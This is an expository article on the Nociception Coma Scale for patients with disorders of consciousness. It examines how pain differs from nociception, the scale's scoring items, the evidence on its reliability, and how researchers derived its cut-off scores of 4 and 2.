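# Nociception and felt pain in the Nociception Coma Scale

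## Nociception, pain and patients who cannot report it

The Nociception Coma Scale is a bedside scale for people who have survived a severe brain injury and cannot communicate. An examiner applies a noxious stimulus, usually hard pressure on the bed of a fingernail, and scores the patient's responses. The original scale of 2010 has motor, verbal, visual and facial items, with a total score from 0 to 12. The revised scale of 2012 leaves out the visual items and runs from 0 to 9. Clinicians use the score to help decide whether a patient needs painkillers.

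The scale is named for nociception, but decisions about painkillers are usually about pain. *Pain and Nociception in Disorders of Consciousness*, by Chatelle, Laureys and Demertzi, presents the scale as a tool for assessing both. Whether one score can serve for both depends on how closely they are correlated, and in patients with brain damage they may not be correlated at all.

### The two definitions

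The standard definitions come from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). Its *Pain Terms* (2011) defines nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli" and a noxious stimulus as one that damages or threatens to damage normal tissue. A note adds that the encoding may have autonomic consequences, such as a rise in blood pressure, or behavioural ones, such as pulling a limb away, and that "pain sensation is not necessarily implied". A physiologist with the right instruments could record the encoding and its consequences without the patient's report.

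IASP revised its definition of pain in 2020. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...", and describes the two years of argument behind the new wording. One of the six accompanying notes separates pain from nociception and warns against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. Another states that speech is only one of several behaviours that express pain, so a person who cannot communicate may still be in pain.

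The 2011 list already had a note to much the same effect, but the definition above it still ended with "or described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require someone who could describe the pain. The task force that drafted the 2020 version first tried "perceived as such damage". After criticism from the philosopher Murat Aydede, some members came to think that this might exclude newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals, all of whom they had meant to include. They then consulted Peter Singer, who replied with two other philosophers, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, that the old definition conflated what it is for someone to be in pain with how anyone else can tell. They proposed defining pain as a kind of conscious experience and listing its verbal, physiological, behavioural and neural signs separately. A score on the Nociception Coma Scale is one such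 sign, and no definition of pain can establish how reliable it is.

### From the fingernail to the cortex

Pressure on the nail bed excites nociceptors, high-threshold nerve endings that turn the pressure into nerve impulses. The impulses travel inward along Aδ (A-delta) fibres, which have a thin coat of insulating myelin, and C fibres, which have none (Bonin, Lejeune and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness*). In tests on people's legs, Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023), in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, estimated that Aδ signals travel at 5 to 17 metres per second and C signals at a little over 1 metre per second. Over a metre of nerve, the C signal arrives more than half a second after the Aδ signal.

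Both sorts of fibre end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter, where they connect to a second neuron. For most fibres, the signal then travels up the spinothalamic tract to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on to the primary and secondary somatosensory cortices, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Researchers often call these regions the pain network or pain matrix, though they also respond to other salient events. Other pathways run from the cortex down through the brainstem to the dorsal horn, and activity in them can weaken or strengthen the signals the cord sends up.

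Withdrawal of the limb does not need the upper part of this route. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* explains that dorsal horn neurons also connect to motor neurons at the front of the cord, which make the muscles pull the limb away, and to sympathetic neurons in the cord, which drive autonomic responses such as a change in blood pressure. The same page places the circuitry of nociception mainly in the spinal cord. This is right for the reflexes but too narrow for nociception as IASP defines it, because any central neuron that encodes a noxious stimulus takes part, including neurons in the thalamus and cortex.

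More elaborate responses can also arise below the cortex. In *Pain Perception in Disorders of Consciousness*, Demertzi, Racine and colleagues (2012) attribute eye opening, faster breathing, a rising heart rate and even occasional grimacing or crying after a noxious stimulus to subcortical activity. Infants with anencephaly, who lack most of the cerebral hemispheres, also show such behaviour. A grimace does not require a working cortex, though a relative who instinctively takes it for pain may be right.

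Researchers are less certain where along the route felt pain arises. On most accounts, it requires the thalamus and several cortical areas to work together. Bonin and colleagues also report a dissenting proposal that the brainstem may give rise to felt pain. Its proponents point out that electrically stimulating the visual cortex makes people see light, whereas stimulating cortical areas in the pain network generally does not hurt. The posterior insula is one exception, as stimulating it has sometimes caused pain, but people with damage to the insula still feel pain. If the brainstem proposal were correct, extensive cortical damage would be much weaker evidence that a patient feels nothing.

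### Reflexes without pain, and pain without a stimulus

A complete spinal cord injury stops signals from below the injury from reaching the brain, but can leave the reflex circuits there working. Franz and colleagues used brief laser pulses to apply noxious heat to the legs and feet of 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 people without. They recorded activity in two lower-leg muscles and asked participants to rate their pain from 0 to 100 after each pulse. The six participants with complete injuries reported no pain from any pulse. More than two-thirds of the injured group had withdrawal reflexes. Only nine of the 15 had incomplete injuries, so at least two of the six who reported no pain must have had withdrawal reflexes.

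The uninjured participants rated the pulses at about 15 on average, compared with 2 to 5 in the injured group, but their reflexes were rarer and far weaker. This was partly by design, because the researchers had chosen intensities that seldom move a healthy leg. Still, they found no significant correlation between how painful people found the pulses and how often the leg muscles responded, though they could have missed a modest one because the sample was so small.

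When a spinal cord injury abolishes all voluntary movement below it, the reflex that survives is slower than normal. According to *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury*, the usual quick contraction, 50 to 70 milliseconds after the stimulus, disappears and a slower one replaces it. Autonomic responses can survive too. An older clinical account, *Reflex Conditions in Gross Injuries of the Spinal Cord*, describes a "mass-reflex" in which a scratch on the sole of the foot causes a flexor spasm, heavy sweating and emptying of the bladder.

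Writers on animal pain also cite spinal injuries. *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* uses them to support the conclusion that reflexes are neither good evidence for pain nor a measure of it. This goes a little too far. In someone with an intact nervous system, a vigorous withdrawal usually does come with pain, so it is some evidence of pain. The spinal injuries show only that withdrawal can occur without pain.

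Pain can also occur with no noxious stimulus. After a stroke that damages the sensory pathways of the brain, some people develop central post-stroke pain. *Post-stroke pain syndromes in Africa* lists its usual forms as spontaneous burning, aching or electric-shock-like pain in the part of the body that corresponds to the damaged pathway. That part of the body may itself be uninjured. *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin* gives estimated rates of 1% to 12% after strokes along these pathways and 25% to 33% after strokes in the thalamus. Such cases also pose a problem for the IASP definition of pain. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that the 2020 wording ties pain to tissue damage and then allows exceptions.

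Central pain is a real possibility in patients with severe brain injuries. Zasler, Formisano and Aloisi (2022), in *Pain in Persons with Disorders of Consciousness*, include thalamic pain among its common causes in this group. Pressing a fingernail does not test for central pain. The usual questionnaires for pain from nerve damage rely on patients' answers, and Bonin and colleagues found no study that addressed the difficulty of assessing such pain in patients who cannot answer.

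### Coma and the states that can follow it

Clinicians classify these patients by wakefulness, which they can see, and awareness, which they must infer from behaviour. In coma both are absent and the eyes stay closed. In the vegetative state, patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, and most breathe without a ventilator, but all their movements appear to be reflexes. Bryan Jennett and Fred Plum named the condition in 1972. *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* later introduced that name for it because "vegetative" had acquired a negative connotation, and both names remain in use.

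The minimally conscious state, in which patients show reproducible but intermittent signs of awareness, became a separate diagnosis in 2002. *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients* (Contrada, Morone and colleagues, 2026) gives the current subdivision into "minus" and "plus" forms. Patients in the "minus" form may follow a moving object with their eyes, or localise a noxious stimulus by moving a limb to the point of stimulation. Patients in the "plus" form show some sign of language, such as obeying a command or speaking an intelligible word. Contrada and colleagues also count functional communication under "plus", but on the more usual rule, which Bonin and colleagues follow, a patient who regains functional communication, or who can again use objects for their purpose, has emerged from the minimally conscious state.

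People with locked-in syndrome can look as though they have one of these conditions, but they are fully conscious. Damage to the brainstem, typically at the front of the pons, paralyses their limbs and face. Most can communicate by blinking or by moving their eyes up and down. In the complete form of the syndrome, even the eyelids do not move, and Demertzi and colleagues warn that an examiner can then mistake the person for unconscious. This mistake matters because the person may be in pain. In a 2022 survey that Bonin and colleagues cite, half of the locked-in respondents had pain that they did not communicate to others.

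The standard instrument for telling the states apart is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a bedside examination with 23 items in six groups: auditory, visual, motor, oromotor and verbal, communication, and arousal. The items in each group range from no response or a reflex to behaviour that requires some understanding. The diagnosis depends on which items the patient achieves, not the total score. Someone who opens their eyes but shows only reflexes is in a vegetative state. Following a mirror with the eyes or localising a noxious stimulus is enough for a diagnosis of minimally conscious state, so the response to a noxious stimulus already helps determine the diagnosis. Patients who consistently follow commands are in the "plus" form of this state, and those who accurately answer yes-or-no questions have emerged from it. Reliable answers through eye movements suggest locked-in syndrome in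 a patient who otherwise cannot move.

Most of these items require movement, which the injury has often impaired. Bonin and colleagues put the prevalence of spastic paresis, a combination of weakness and muscle overactivity, at 59% to 96% in this population. A patient may therefore fail an item because they lack the strength or control to respond. Brain measurements also suggest that some people whose behaviour shows no awareness are covertly conscious.

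### The 1994 view, and the missing report

For years, a diagnosis of vegetative state seemed to settle whether a patient could feel pain. *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state* (1994), the consensus statement of the Multi-Society Task Force, defined the condition as "complete unawareness of the self and the environment", accompanied by cycles of sleep and waking. The main American neurological societies approved the statement. According to Demertzi and colleagues, the Task Force ruled out pain in these patients and therefore made no recommendations for managing it. In Focus' *Caring for Patients in Persistent Vegetative State (PVS)* (2005), an ethics bulletin from the time of the legal battle over Terri Schiavo's feeding tube, contains a short version of the argument, that patients in a vegetative state cannot suffer "by definition" because they lack self-awareness.

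This deduction is sound, since pain is an experience and a person who is wholly unaware has no experiences. Applying it to a particular patient is harder, because the Task Force's diagnostic criteria require only that doctors find no evidence of awareness or of purposeful or voluntary responses to stimuli, including noxious ones. In *The 1994 Multi-Society Task Force consensus statement on the persistent vegetative state*, Howsepian noted that the panel moved within a single paragraph from patients "without detectable awareness" to patients who are unconscious. He also suggested that a conscious person might meet the criteria, because severe apraxia (an inability to organise movements), agnosia (an inability to recognise things) and a quiet delirium could together produce the same lack of behaviour. He granted that this may be the less economical explanation, but it is possible and the criteria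 do not exclude it.

The Task Force also did not persuade everyone who looked after such patients. The Royal College of Physicians in Britain recommended sedatives after the withdrawal of treatment because it recognised that pain and suffering were possible. In a European survey of 2,059 health professionals that Chatelle and colleagues describe, 56% of doctors and 68% of paramedical staff thought that vegetative patients can feel pain, and 96% and 97% thought that minimally conscious patients can. The survey shows that the 1994 position was far from settled opinion by then, though it is not evidence of what the patients feel. Researchers went on to test that position with brain scans and closer observation of behaviour.

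All such tests are hard to validate because researchers normally check a pain measure against what people report, and these patients cannot report their pain. Patients who can report it mark it on a visual analogue scale, a line from no pain to the worst imaginable, and a good measure should rise and fall with their marks. Raja and colleagues cite an earlier IASP task force, which concluded that brain imaging could not replace a verbal report. The examples of nociception without pain and pain without nociception also depend on reports, since people with complete spinal cord injuries can say that the heat did not hurt, and people with strokes can say that the arm burns.

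Patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state cannot fill in a visual analogue scale, as Zasler and colleagues note, or give any reliable answer about pain. Chatelle and colleagues point out that this is true by definition, since a patient who could communicate functionally would have a different diagnosis. The Nociception Coma Scale is meant for these two groups, so anyone validating its scores has to compare them with something other than patients' reports of pain.

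## What the scale scores, item by item

The scale first appeared in *The nociception coma scale* (2010), by Schnakers, Chatelle and colleagues, mainly at the University of Liège in Belgium. They drew on pain scales for newborns and for people with advanced dementia, because nobody had yet made one for patients recovering from coma. In *Pain issues in disorders of consciousness* (2014), Chatelle, Thibaut and colleagues gave two reasons for naming the scale after nociception. It had to cover vegetative patients, most of whom seemed to process a noxious stimulus only at a low level, as well as minimally conscious patients, whose brain responses suggested pain. The developers also found it difficult to speak of pain when no patient could report any. The 2012 paper that introduced the revised scale, by Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues, nevertheless used the word "pain" in its title, *A sensitive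 scale to assess nociceptive pain in patients*.

The scale initially included breathing items. The developers dropped them because breathing is hard to judge without a monitor, which patients outside intensive care often lack. They also cited studies in which bodily measures like this were unrelated to people's own reports of pain and changed as much after a harmless stimulus as after a noxious one.

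### The items

The examiner scores each kind of response from 0 to 3 and adds up the scores. Asterisks in the table mark the items that count as signs of consciousness on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised.

| Points | Motor | Verbal | Visual (original scale only) | Facial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Localisation* | Intelligible words* | Fixation* | Cry |
| 2 | Flexion withdrawal | Vocalisation | Eye movements | Grimace |
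| 1 | Abnormal posturing | Groaning | Startle | Oral reflexive movement or startle |
| 0 | None, or flaccid | None | None | None |

The motor items are also the lowest four on the motor part of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. *CRS-R Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Administration and Scoring Guidelines* (Giacino, Bodien and Chatelle, 2020) defines them. Abnormal posturing is a slow, stereotyped bending or straightening of the limbs immediately after the stimulus. In flexion withdrawal, a limb moves away from the point of stimulation. Localisation requires a second limb. If the examiner squeezes a finger of the left hand, the right hand has to touch that finger or the examiner's hand. Pulling the left hand away, however fast, counts only as flexion withdrawal.

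Giacino and colleagues require intelligible speech to include two different words, each containing a consonant, a vowel and another consonant, so "mom" counts but "ma" does not. The words need not fit the situation. If raters apply the same criteria to the Nociception Coma Scale, a patient can get the top score on the verbal subscale without saying anything about pain. Groaning gets 1 point and vocalisation 2, but the protocol in the 2012 paper defines neither, so the rater has to decide how to tell them apart.

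Grimacing and crying have no counterpart on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Chatelle, Hauger and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Nociception and Pain in Participants*, recorded both behaviors in 85 patients. After a noxious stimulus, 47% of the minimally conscious patients grimaced and 11% cried, compared with 18% and 4% of the vegetative patients. After taps on the hand, 6% of the whole group grimaced and nobody cried. Crying is rarer than grimacing and earns more points. It can also mislead, because some patients cry constantly for no apparent reason. Chatelle and colleagues (2014) advise examiners who see crying or grimacing at rest to check whether it recurs when they move the patient or press on a possibly painful area.

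### Pressing the nail

In the procedure described in the 2012 paper, the patient's eyes must be open. The examiner watches for a minute and scores whatever the patient does unprompted, then uses a force gauge to press on the nail bed of the middle finger, first on one hand and then on the other. The pressure rises gradually, lasts at least 5 seconds and stops when the patient responds. The examiner observes for 10 seconds after each stimulus and keeps the better of the two responses. The researchers needed less than five minutes per patient, even with an extra test of responses to touch.

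The examiner stops pressing when the patient responds, so some patients receive more pressure than others. The average in the 2012 study was about 53 newtons per square centimetre, roughly the weight of 5.4 kilograms on each square centimetre, and it was similar in the two diagnostic groups. The score does not account for the pressure applied, so a patient who withdraws at a light squeeze gets the same 2 points as one who withdraws only at full force.

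Two patients with the same total may differ a good deal in how much pressure it takes to make them react. Sattin, Schnakers and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence of altered pressure pain thresholds in persons with disorders of consciousness*, found lower pressure pain thresholds in 60 patients than in 40 healthy people, and raised the possibility that severe brain injury and its complications make patients more sensitive. The comparison is not straightforward, because a healthy volunteer can say when the pressure begins to hurt, while researchers have to infer a patient's threshold from behaviour.

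Using the better side's score makes sense when an injury has weakened one arm. It is also lenient, because a single localising movement scores 3 points, whereas Giacino and colleagues require localisation on two trials out of four.

A motor score of 0 can mean that the patient did not respond or that the limb is flaccid, with too little muscle tone to move. *CRSR FAQs* (2020) requires an examiner who cannot administer an item of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised to leave it blank, record the reason and give no total. The protocol printed in the 2012 paper has no code for an item that cannot be administered, but the study reduced this ambiguity by excluding patients with flaccid paralysis of the arms. The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised has some of the same ambiguity, because its motor score of 0 also covers limbs that are too stiff or too flaccid to move.

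### Checking one behavioural scale against others

Schnakers and colleagues tested the original scale on 48 patients, 28 in a vegetative state and 20 in a minimally conscious state. The patients came from intensive care, neurology wards, rehabilitation centres and nursing homes. The researchers applied pressure to a fingernail and scored the responses on this scale and four older ones. Two of the older scales, the Neonatal Infant Pain Scale and the Faces, Legs, Activity, Cry, Consolability scale (FLACC), are for infants and small children. The other two, Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia and the Checklist of Non-verbal Pain Indicators, are for people with dementia.

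The researchers reported good rank correlations between the new scale and the other four, meaning that the scales put the patients in much the same order. This was worth checking, since a very different order would have needed explaining. But part of the agreement comes from shared content. FLACC has points for facial expression, leg movements and crying, and the dementia scales also have items for the face and voice, so one grimace can raise a patient's score on several scales at once. If the grimace was purely subcortical in some of these patients and they felt no pain, all the scales would have wrongly indicated pain, and the correlations would have been just as good.

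The older scales have some evidence of their own. Many people with dementia can still rate their pain, and *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* covers ten studies of such ratings. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether the behaviours on a dementia scale go with reported pain, at least in milder cases. They can't do this with newborns, who cannot report their pain. The four comparison scales are also not all very precise. In the same review, agreement between raters on the Checklist of Non-verbal Pain Indicators ranges only from 0.45 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect.

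Even if a dementia scale tracked reported pain perfectly, the reports came from conscious people, and a grimace that accompanies pain in them may not accompany pain in someone whose cortex is badly damaged. The 2010 comparison supports the claim that the new scale picks up behaviours clinicians already treat as signs of pain, but it cannot show that those behaviours are signs of pain in these patients.

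Researchers have tested another pain scale on brain-injured patients who can report pain. *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool-Neuro in brain-injured adults* describes a study in intensive care in which more than half of the patients were conscious. Among those who were also free of delirium, scores correlated moderately with the patients' own pain ratings, both at rest and during nociceptive procedures. An earlier Italian study of the original tool found a correlation of only 0.38. Behaviour was therefore a rough guide to pain even in patients who could report it, and extending the result to patients who cannot requires a further assumption.

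In the 2010 study, minimally conscious patients scored higher than vegetative patients on the new scale, while none of the four older scales separated the groups significantly. The developers took this as a sign that the scale suited patients recovering from coma. The difference is consistent with minimally conscious patients feeling more pain, but some difference was likely anyway, because a patient who localises, fixates or speaks intelligibly no longer meets the criteria for a vegetative state.

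### Why the visual items went

Patients may move their eyes or grimace spontaneously, or because someone has touched them, and the 2010 study had no way of separating such behaviour from a response to the noxious stimulus. Chatelle and colleagues (2012) therefore scored 64 patients, 27 vegetative and 37 minimally conscious, under three conditions: at rest, after five quick taps on each shoulder, and after nail pressure. These were the average subscores:

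| Subscale | At rest | After taps | After nail pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Verbal | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Visual | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Facial | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.43 |

The taps did not significantly change the motor, verbal or facial subscores, but nail pressure raised all three. The visual subscore almost tripled after the taps and rose only a little more after nail pressure. Among the visual items, startle, eye movements and fixation were about as common after a touch as after nail pressure. Someone in pain may well look towards the sore finger, but they may also look up when tapped on the shoulder, so eye movement does not help an examiner tell pain from touch.

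The rise in the visual score between taps and nail pressure narrowly missed statistical significance. Its p-value was 0.02, and the researchers had set the threshold at 0.017 to allow for multiple comparisons. A larger study might find a real difference, but probably a small one. The gap was about a quarter of a point, compared with more than a point for both the motor and the facial items, so dropping the visual items was reasonable.

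Without the visual items, the remaining averages add up to about 0.6 at rest, 0.5 after the taps and 3.4 after nail pressure, so a touch no longer raises the total. On the original scale, the taps had raised the average total from 0.92 to 1.48. The researchers marked this rise as significant in their table but wrote in their discussion that there was no significant difference. They also reported that the sensitivity of a cut-off score of 4 improved from 46% to 73%. The deletion alone cannot have caused this improvement, because removing points cannot raise anyone's score above a fixed cut-off.

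The researchers did not repeat the comparison with the infant and dementia scales for the shortened version. They argued that its subscales had already passed that test as parts of the original.

### Adding up the points

A patient who pulls the hand away, grimaces and groans scores 2, 2 and 1 points on the revised scale, a total of 5, but none of these responses is a sign of consciousness on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. A second patient reaches across with the free hand and finds the squeezed finger, but makes no sound and keeps a blank face. This patient scores only 3, although this response, called localisation, is enough for a diagnosis of minimally conscious state. A third patient who stiffens into an abnormal posture, groans and makes a chewing movement also scores 3.

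Twelve combinations of subscores add up to 5, and six of them contain no sign of consciousness. A patient can score as high as 7 without showing a sign of consciousness, by withdrawing the hand, vocalising and crying. In practice vegetative patients seem to score much lower. None of the 27 in the 2012 study scored above 4 on the revised scale after nail pressure, while the minimally conscious patients ranged from 2 to 8. So everyone in that sample who scored 5 or more had a diagnosis of minimally conscious state, but the scoring rules do not guarantee that this will hold in other samples.

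Adding the item scores is a problem because the items are ordinal. Their numbers rank the responses but do not measure the distance between them, just as finishing positions in a race do not give the runners' times. Adding them assumes that the step from withdrawal to localisation is the same size as the step from a grimace to a cry, or from silence to a groan. Nobody has shown that these steps are equal, or even said what units could measure them.

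The numbers assigned to the responses can determine which patient gets the higher total score. If the developers had numbered the motor responses 0, 1, 2 and 6 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the responses would be in the same order, but a patient who only localises would score 6 instead of 3. A patient who withdraws, grimaces and groans would still score 5, which would now be the lower total.

Some comparisons hold however the responses are numbered, as long as their order stays the same. If one patient scores at least as high as another on every subscale, their total will be at least as high too. The same applies to one patient examined twice. A patient who withdrew, grimaced and groaned in the morning but only stiffened slightly in the afternoon responded less the second time under any such numbering. If a patient stops localising but starts to cry, the motor score falls and the facial score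 rises. The total cannot show this, and on the revised scale it may not change at all.

It is also doubtful that higher scores within each subscale mean more pain. López-López, Robleda-Font and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validation Study of the Spanish Translation*, a study of a later version of the scale, take higher totals to reflect a more intense behavioural response. Yet a patient whose pain gets worse has no obvious reason to go from withdrawing a hand to localising with the other one. Localisation is a more organised movement, which the patient may be unable to make. Similarly, people who can speak often groan instead when in severe pain, and would score 1 point for groaning rather than 3 for speaking. The points seem to measure partly how strongly the patient reacts and partly how much the injured brain can still do.

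Scales of consciousness can avoid this problem. *SECONDs administration guidelines* describes the Simplified Evaluation of Consciousness Disorders, in which each score corresponds to a level of consciousness. A score of 1 means a vegetative state, and scores from 2 to 5 mean the "minus" form of the minimally conscious state. Localisation of a noxious stimulus is one of the items. A clinician who uses the revised Nociception Coma Scale can recover some of the lost information by recording the three subscores with the total.

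### Do the subscales go together, and do raters agree?

A total is easier to interpret if its parts tend to rise and fall together, a property called internal consistency. Some correlations in the 2018 study suggest that the motor subscale is largely unrelated to the verbal and facial ones. Across all 85 patients, the motor subscore of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised was almost interchangeable with that of the revised Nociception Coma Scale, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Its correlation was only 0.10 with the verbal subscore and 0.05 with the facial subscore, so how a patient moved was practically no guide to whether they would also grimace.

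In an umbrella review (a review of reviews), *Psychometric Properties of Pain Scales in Inpatient Settings*, D'Agostino, Giannetta and colleagues (2025) rated the internal consistency and the agreement between raters of both the original and the revised scale as insufficient. They used COSMIN, an international set of standards for health measures, which normally requires a reliability of at least 0.70. "Insufficient" means that the results fell short of the standard; missing or unclear results get a different label. The reviewers rated the scales' correlations with related measures and their responsiveness to change as sufficient.

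Schnakers and colleagues, who developed the scale, had reported much better agreement. In their 2010 study, two examiners scored 15 of the patients at the same time. The team calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and described the results as good to excellent for the total and the subscores. The conflict may partly reflect different standards for good agreement. López-López and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.61 for the 2010 study, which is good by common rules of thumb, where the cutoff is 0.60, but would fail a standard of 0.70. According to Sattin and colleagues, the Italian version, which Schnakers helped to test, kept the good properties of the original.

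Vink, Eskes and colleagues (2014) reported the most impressive figure in a Dutch study, *Nurses assessing pain with the Nociception Coma Scale*. They filmed 10 patients during daily treatment at rest, after a touch and after a noxious stimulus. Twenty-seven nurses from three university hospitals each scored 9 to 12 of the 30 recordings, for a total of 270 assessments. The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for the total score on both scales and between 0.87 and 0.95 for the items. Nurses with more experience of brain-injured patients did not seem to agree better. This is encouraging for a bedside scale, since preliminary evidence in *CRSR FAQs* suggests that experience does affect reliability on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised.

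However, 0.95 is an "average measures" figure. It describes the reliability of several nurses' averaged scores, and on most wards a single nurse does the scoring. With 270 assessments of 30 recordings, there were nine nurses per recording. If the average was over all nine, the standard conversion, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives 0.95 ÷ (9 − 8 × 0.95), or about 0.68, for one nurse. The same conversion reduces the weakest item from 0.87 to about 0.43. By these estimates, the reliability of a single nurse's total score is close to the COSMIN threshold, and that of some items is well below it.

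Agreement was also easier because the recordings included patients at rest, and nurses need little skill to agree that a patient lying still is responding less than one pulling a hand away. All the nurses watched the same films, so differences in how hard people press a fingernail could not affect how well they agreed.

D'Agostino and colleagues had no new data on these points. For both scales they relied on one earlier review of eight studies, Vink, Lucas, Maaskant and colleagues (2017), *Clinimetric properties of the Nociception Coma Scale (-Revised)*. The earlier reviewers called both scales valid and useful, but warned that members of different professions may score patients differently. They also noted that one group of researchers had carried out nearly all the studies, and that nearly all lacked a sample size calculation. The harsher rating in 2025 therefore reflects a stricter reading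 of a small body of evidence. For the revised scale, that rating rests on a single study of adequate quality for both internal consistency and agreement between raters.

Better evidence on agreement now exists for a closely related scale, a version for intubated patients that replaces the verbal items with a group of items on how the patient tolerates the ventilator. López-López and colleagues tested its Spanish translation with two observers, who independently scored 207 patients. The observers agreed well, with a kappa of about 0.80 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.90. This suggests that trained observers can score such behaviours consistently, though the figures do not apply directly to the verbal items.

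Internal consistency was again the weaker point, ranging from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the procedure and the moment of scoring. López-López and colleagues suggested that three groups of items may be too few, and that patients often show only some of the behaviours. About half of their patients also had focal neurological signs, which may have limited what they could express. If so, the injuries partly explain the inconsistency, since a patient whose face is paralysed may still be able to withdraw a hand. Removing the facial items would not help such patients, and would make the scale work less well for those who can grimace but cannot move their arms. The same total can therefore represent a strong response in one part of the body or weak responses in several.

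## Cut-off scores of 4 and 2: telling a noxious stimulus from a touch

A total score is useful on a ward only if staff know how high it must be to matter, so researchers have tried to set a cut-off. In 2012, Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues arrived at 4 for the revised scale in *A sensitive scale to assess nociceptive pain*. In 2018, a larger study that Chatelle also led arrived at 2.

### How researchers choose a cut-off score

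The usual method requires two sets of scores, one recorded when the thing to be detected was present and one when it was absent. For each possible cut-off, the researcher calculates sensitivity, which is the share of the first set that reaches the cut-off, and specificity, which is the share of the second set that falls below it. On the revised scale, a cut-off of 0 would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, because every score reaches it. Raising the cut-off lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

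A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve graphs this trade-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. A test that does no better than chance gives a diagonal line, and a perfect test gives a curve that passes through the top left corner.

The researcher still has to pick a point on the curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) lists ten ways to do this. One common choice, the Youden index, takes the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Another takes the point nearest the top left corner. Both treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, while cost-based methods give them different weights. Someone who worries more about untreated pain than about unnecessary painkillers would choose a lower cut-off.

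All these methods rely on the researcher having sorted the two sets correctly. That sorting depends on the reference standard. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) define this standard in *STARD 2015*, a set of rules for reporting diagnostic studies, as the best available method of establishing whether the target condition is present. They warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the reference standard.

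In the intensive care study *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool-Neuro in brain-injured adults*, the tool's best cut-off was 2 when the researchers counted any reported pain as positive and 3 when they counted only pain of at least 5 out of 10, although the patients' behaviour was the same in both analyses. The Nociception Coma Scale can also be used for purposes other than detecting pain. In *Nociceptive Response Is a Possible Marker of Evolution*, Cortese, Arcuri and colleagues (2021) scored 43 vegetative patients weekly for four weeks to see whether changes in their scores could predict a later improvement in diagnosis. A cut-off chosen on that basis would indicate likely recovery, even though the examiner would be scoring the same withdrawals and grimaces.

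### The 2012 study: a cut-off of 4

Chatelle and colleagues ran the ROC analysis on two scores from each of the 64 patients, counting the score after nail pressure as a positive and the score after the shoulder taps as a negative.

The best cut-off on the revised scale was 4, with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 97%. About 47 of the 64 patients scored at least 4 after nail pressure, and 2 did after the taps. With the visual items included, the best cut-off was also 4, but its sensitivity was only 46%, or about 30 patients.

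Dropping the visual items cannot account for this improvement by itself, so the two analyses probably applied different rules. The paper defines sensitivity as the share of scores "above" the cut-off. On the revised scale, "above" must mean 4 or more, because no vegetative patient scored higher than 4 and the 37 minimally conscious patients could not have supplied all 47 positives. If "above" meant 5 or more on the original scale, some of the improvement came from a change in counting. The counts are also approximate, because the published percentages imply an average score of at least 3.6 after nail pressure, but the average subscores add up to only 3.4.

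When the researchers analysed the diagnostic groups separately, the best cut-off was 4 for minimally conscious patients and 3 for vegetative patients. They attributed the difference to the simpler responses of vegetative patients, such as abnormal posturing, groaning and reflexive mouth movements, which together score 3. Separate cut-offs make sense for detecting a stimulus in groups that respond differently, but they would be strange as thresholds for felt pain. A score of 3 would count as pain in a vegetative patient but not in a minimally conscious patient, who is more likely to feel it.

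The design also made the two stimuli fairly easy to tell apart. A patient can pull a hand away from a squeezed fingernail but can hardly pull away from a tap on the top of the shoulder. The examiner gave a fixed number of taps but increased the pressure on the nail until the patient responded. Nail pressure always came last, 20 to 60 seconds after the taps, because the researchers expected its effects to linger. The precaution was reasonable, but any patient who became more alert or more irritable during the examination would have scored highest at the end.

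### The 2018 study: a cut-off of 2

From 2013 to 2016, Chatelle and colleagues repeated the comparison with 85 patients in six centres in Europe and the United States. The examiner squeezed a finger or toe for 5 seconds and also pressed the ridge of a pencil into the cuticles of the hands and feet. The touch was five taps on each hand, closer to the site of the noxious stimulus than before. A computer script varied the order so that about half the patients received the noxious stimulus first.

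The best cut-off was 2, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 88%, although the researchers had expected to confirm the cut-off of 4. It was also 2 in each diagnostic group, and in patients whose injuries came from trauma, lack of oxygen or other causes. The table converts the percentages from both studies into approximate counts.

| Study and patients | Cut-off | Reached it after a noxious stimulus | Reached it after a touch |
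|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, all | 4 | 47 of 64 | 2 of 64 |
| 2012, minimally conscious | 4 | 31 of 37 | 2 of 37 |
| 2012, vegetative | 3 | 26 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| 2018, all | 2 | 77 of 85 | 10 of 85 |
| 2018, minimally conscious | 2 | 55 of 57 | 5 of 57 |
| 2018, vegetative | 2 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 28 |

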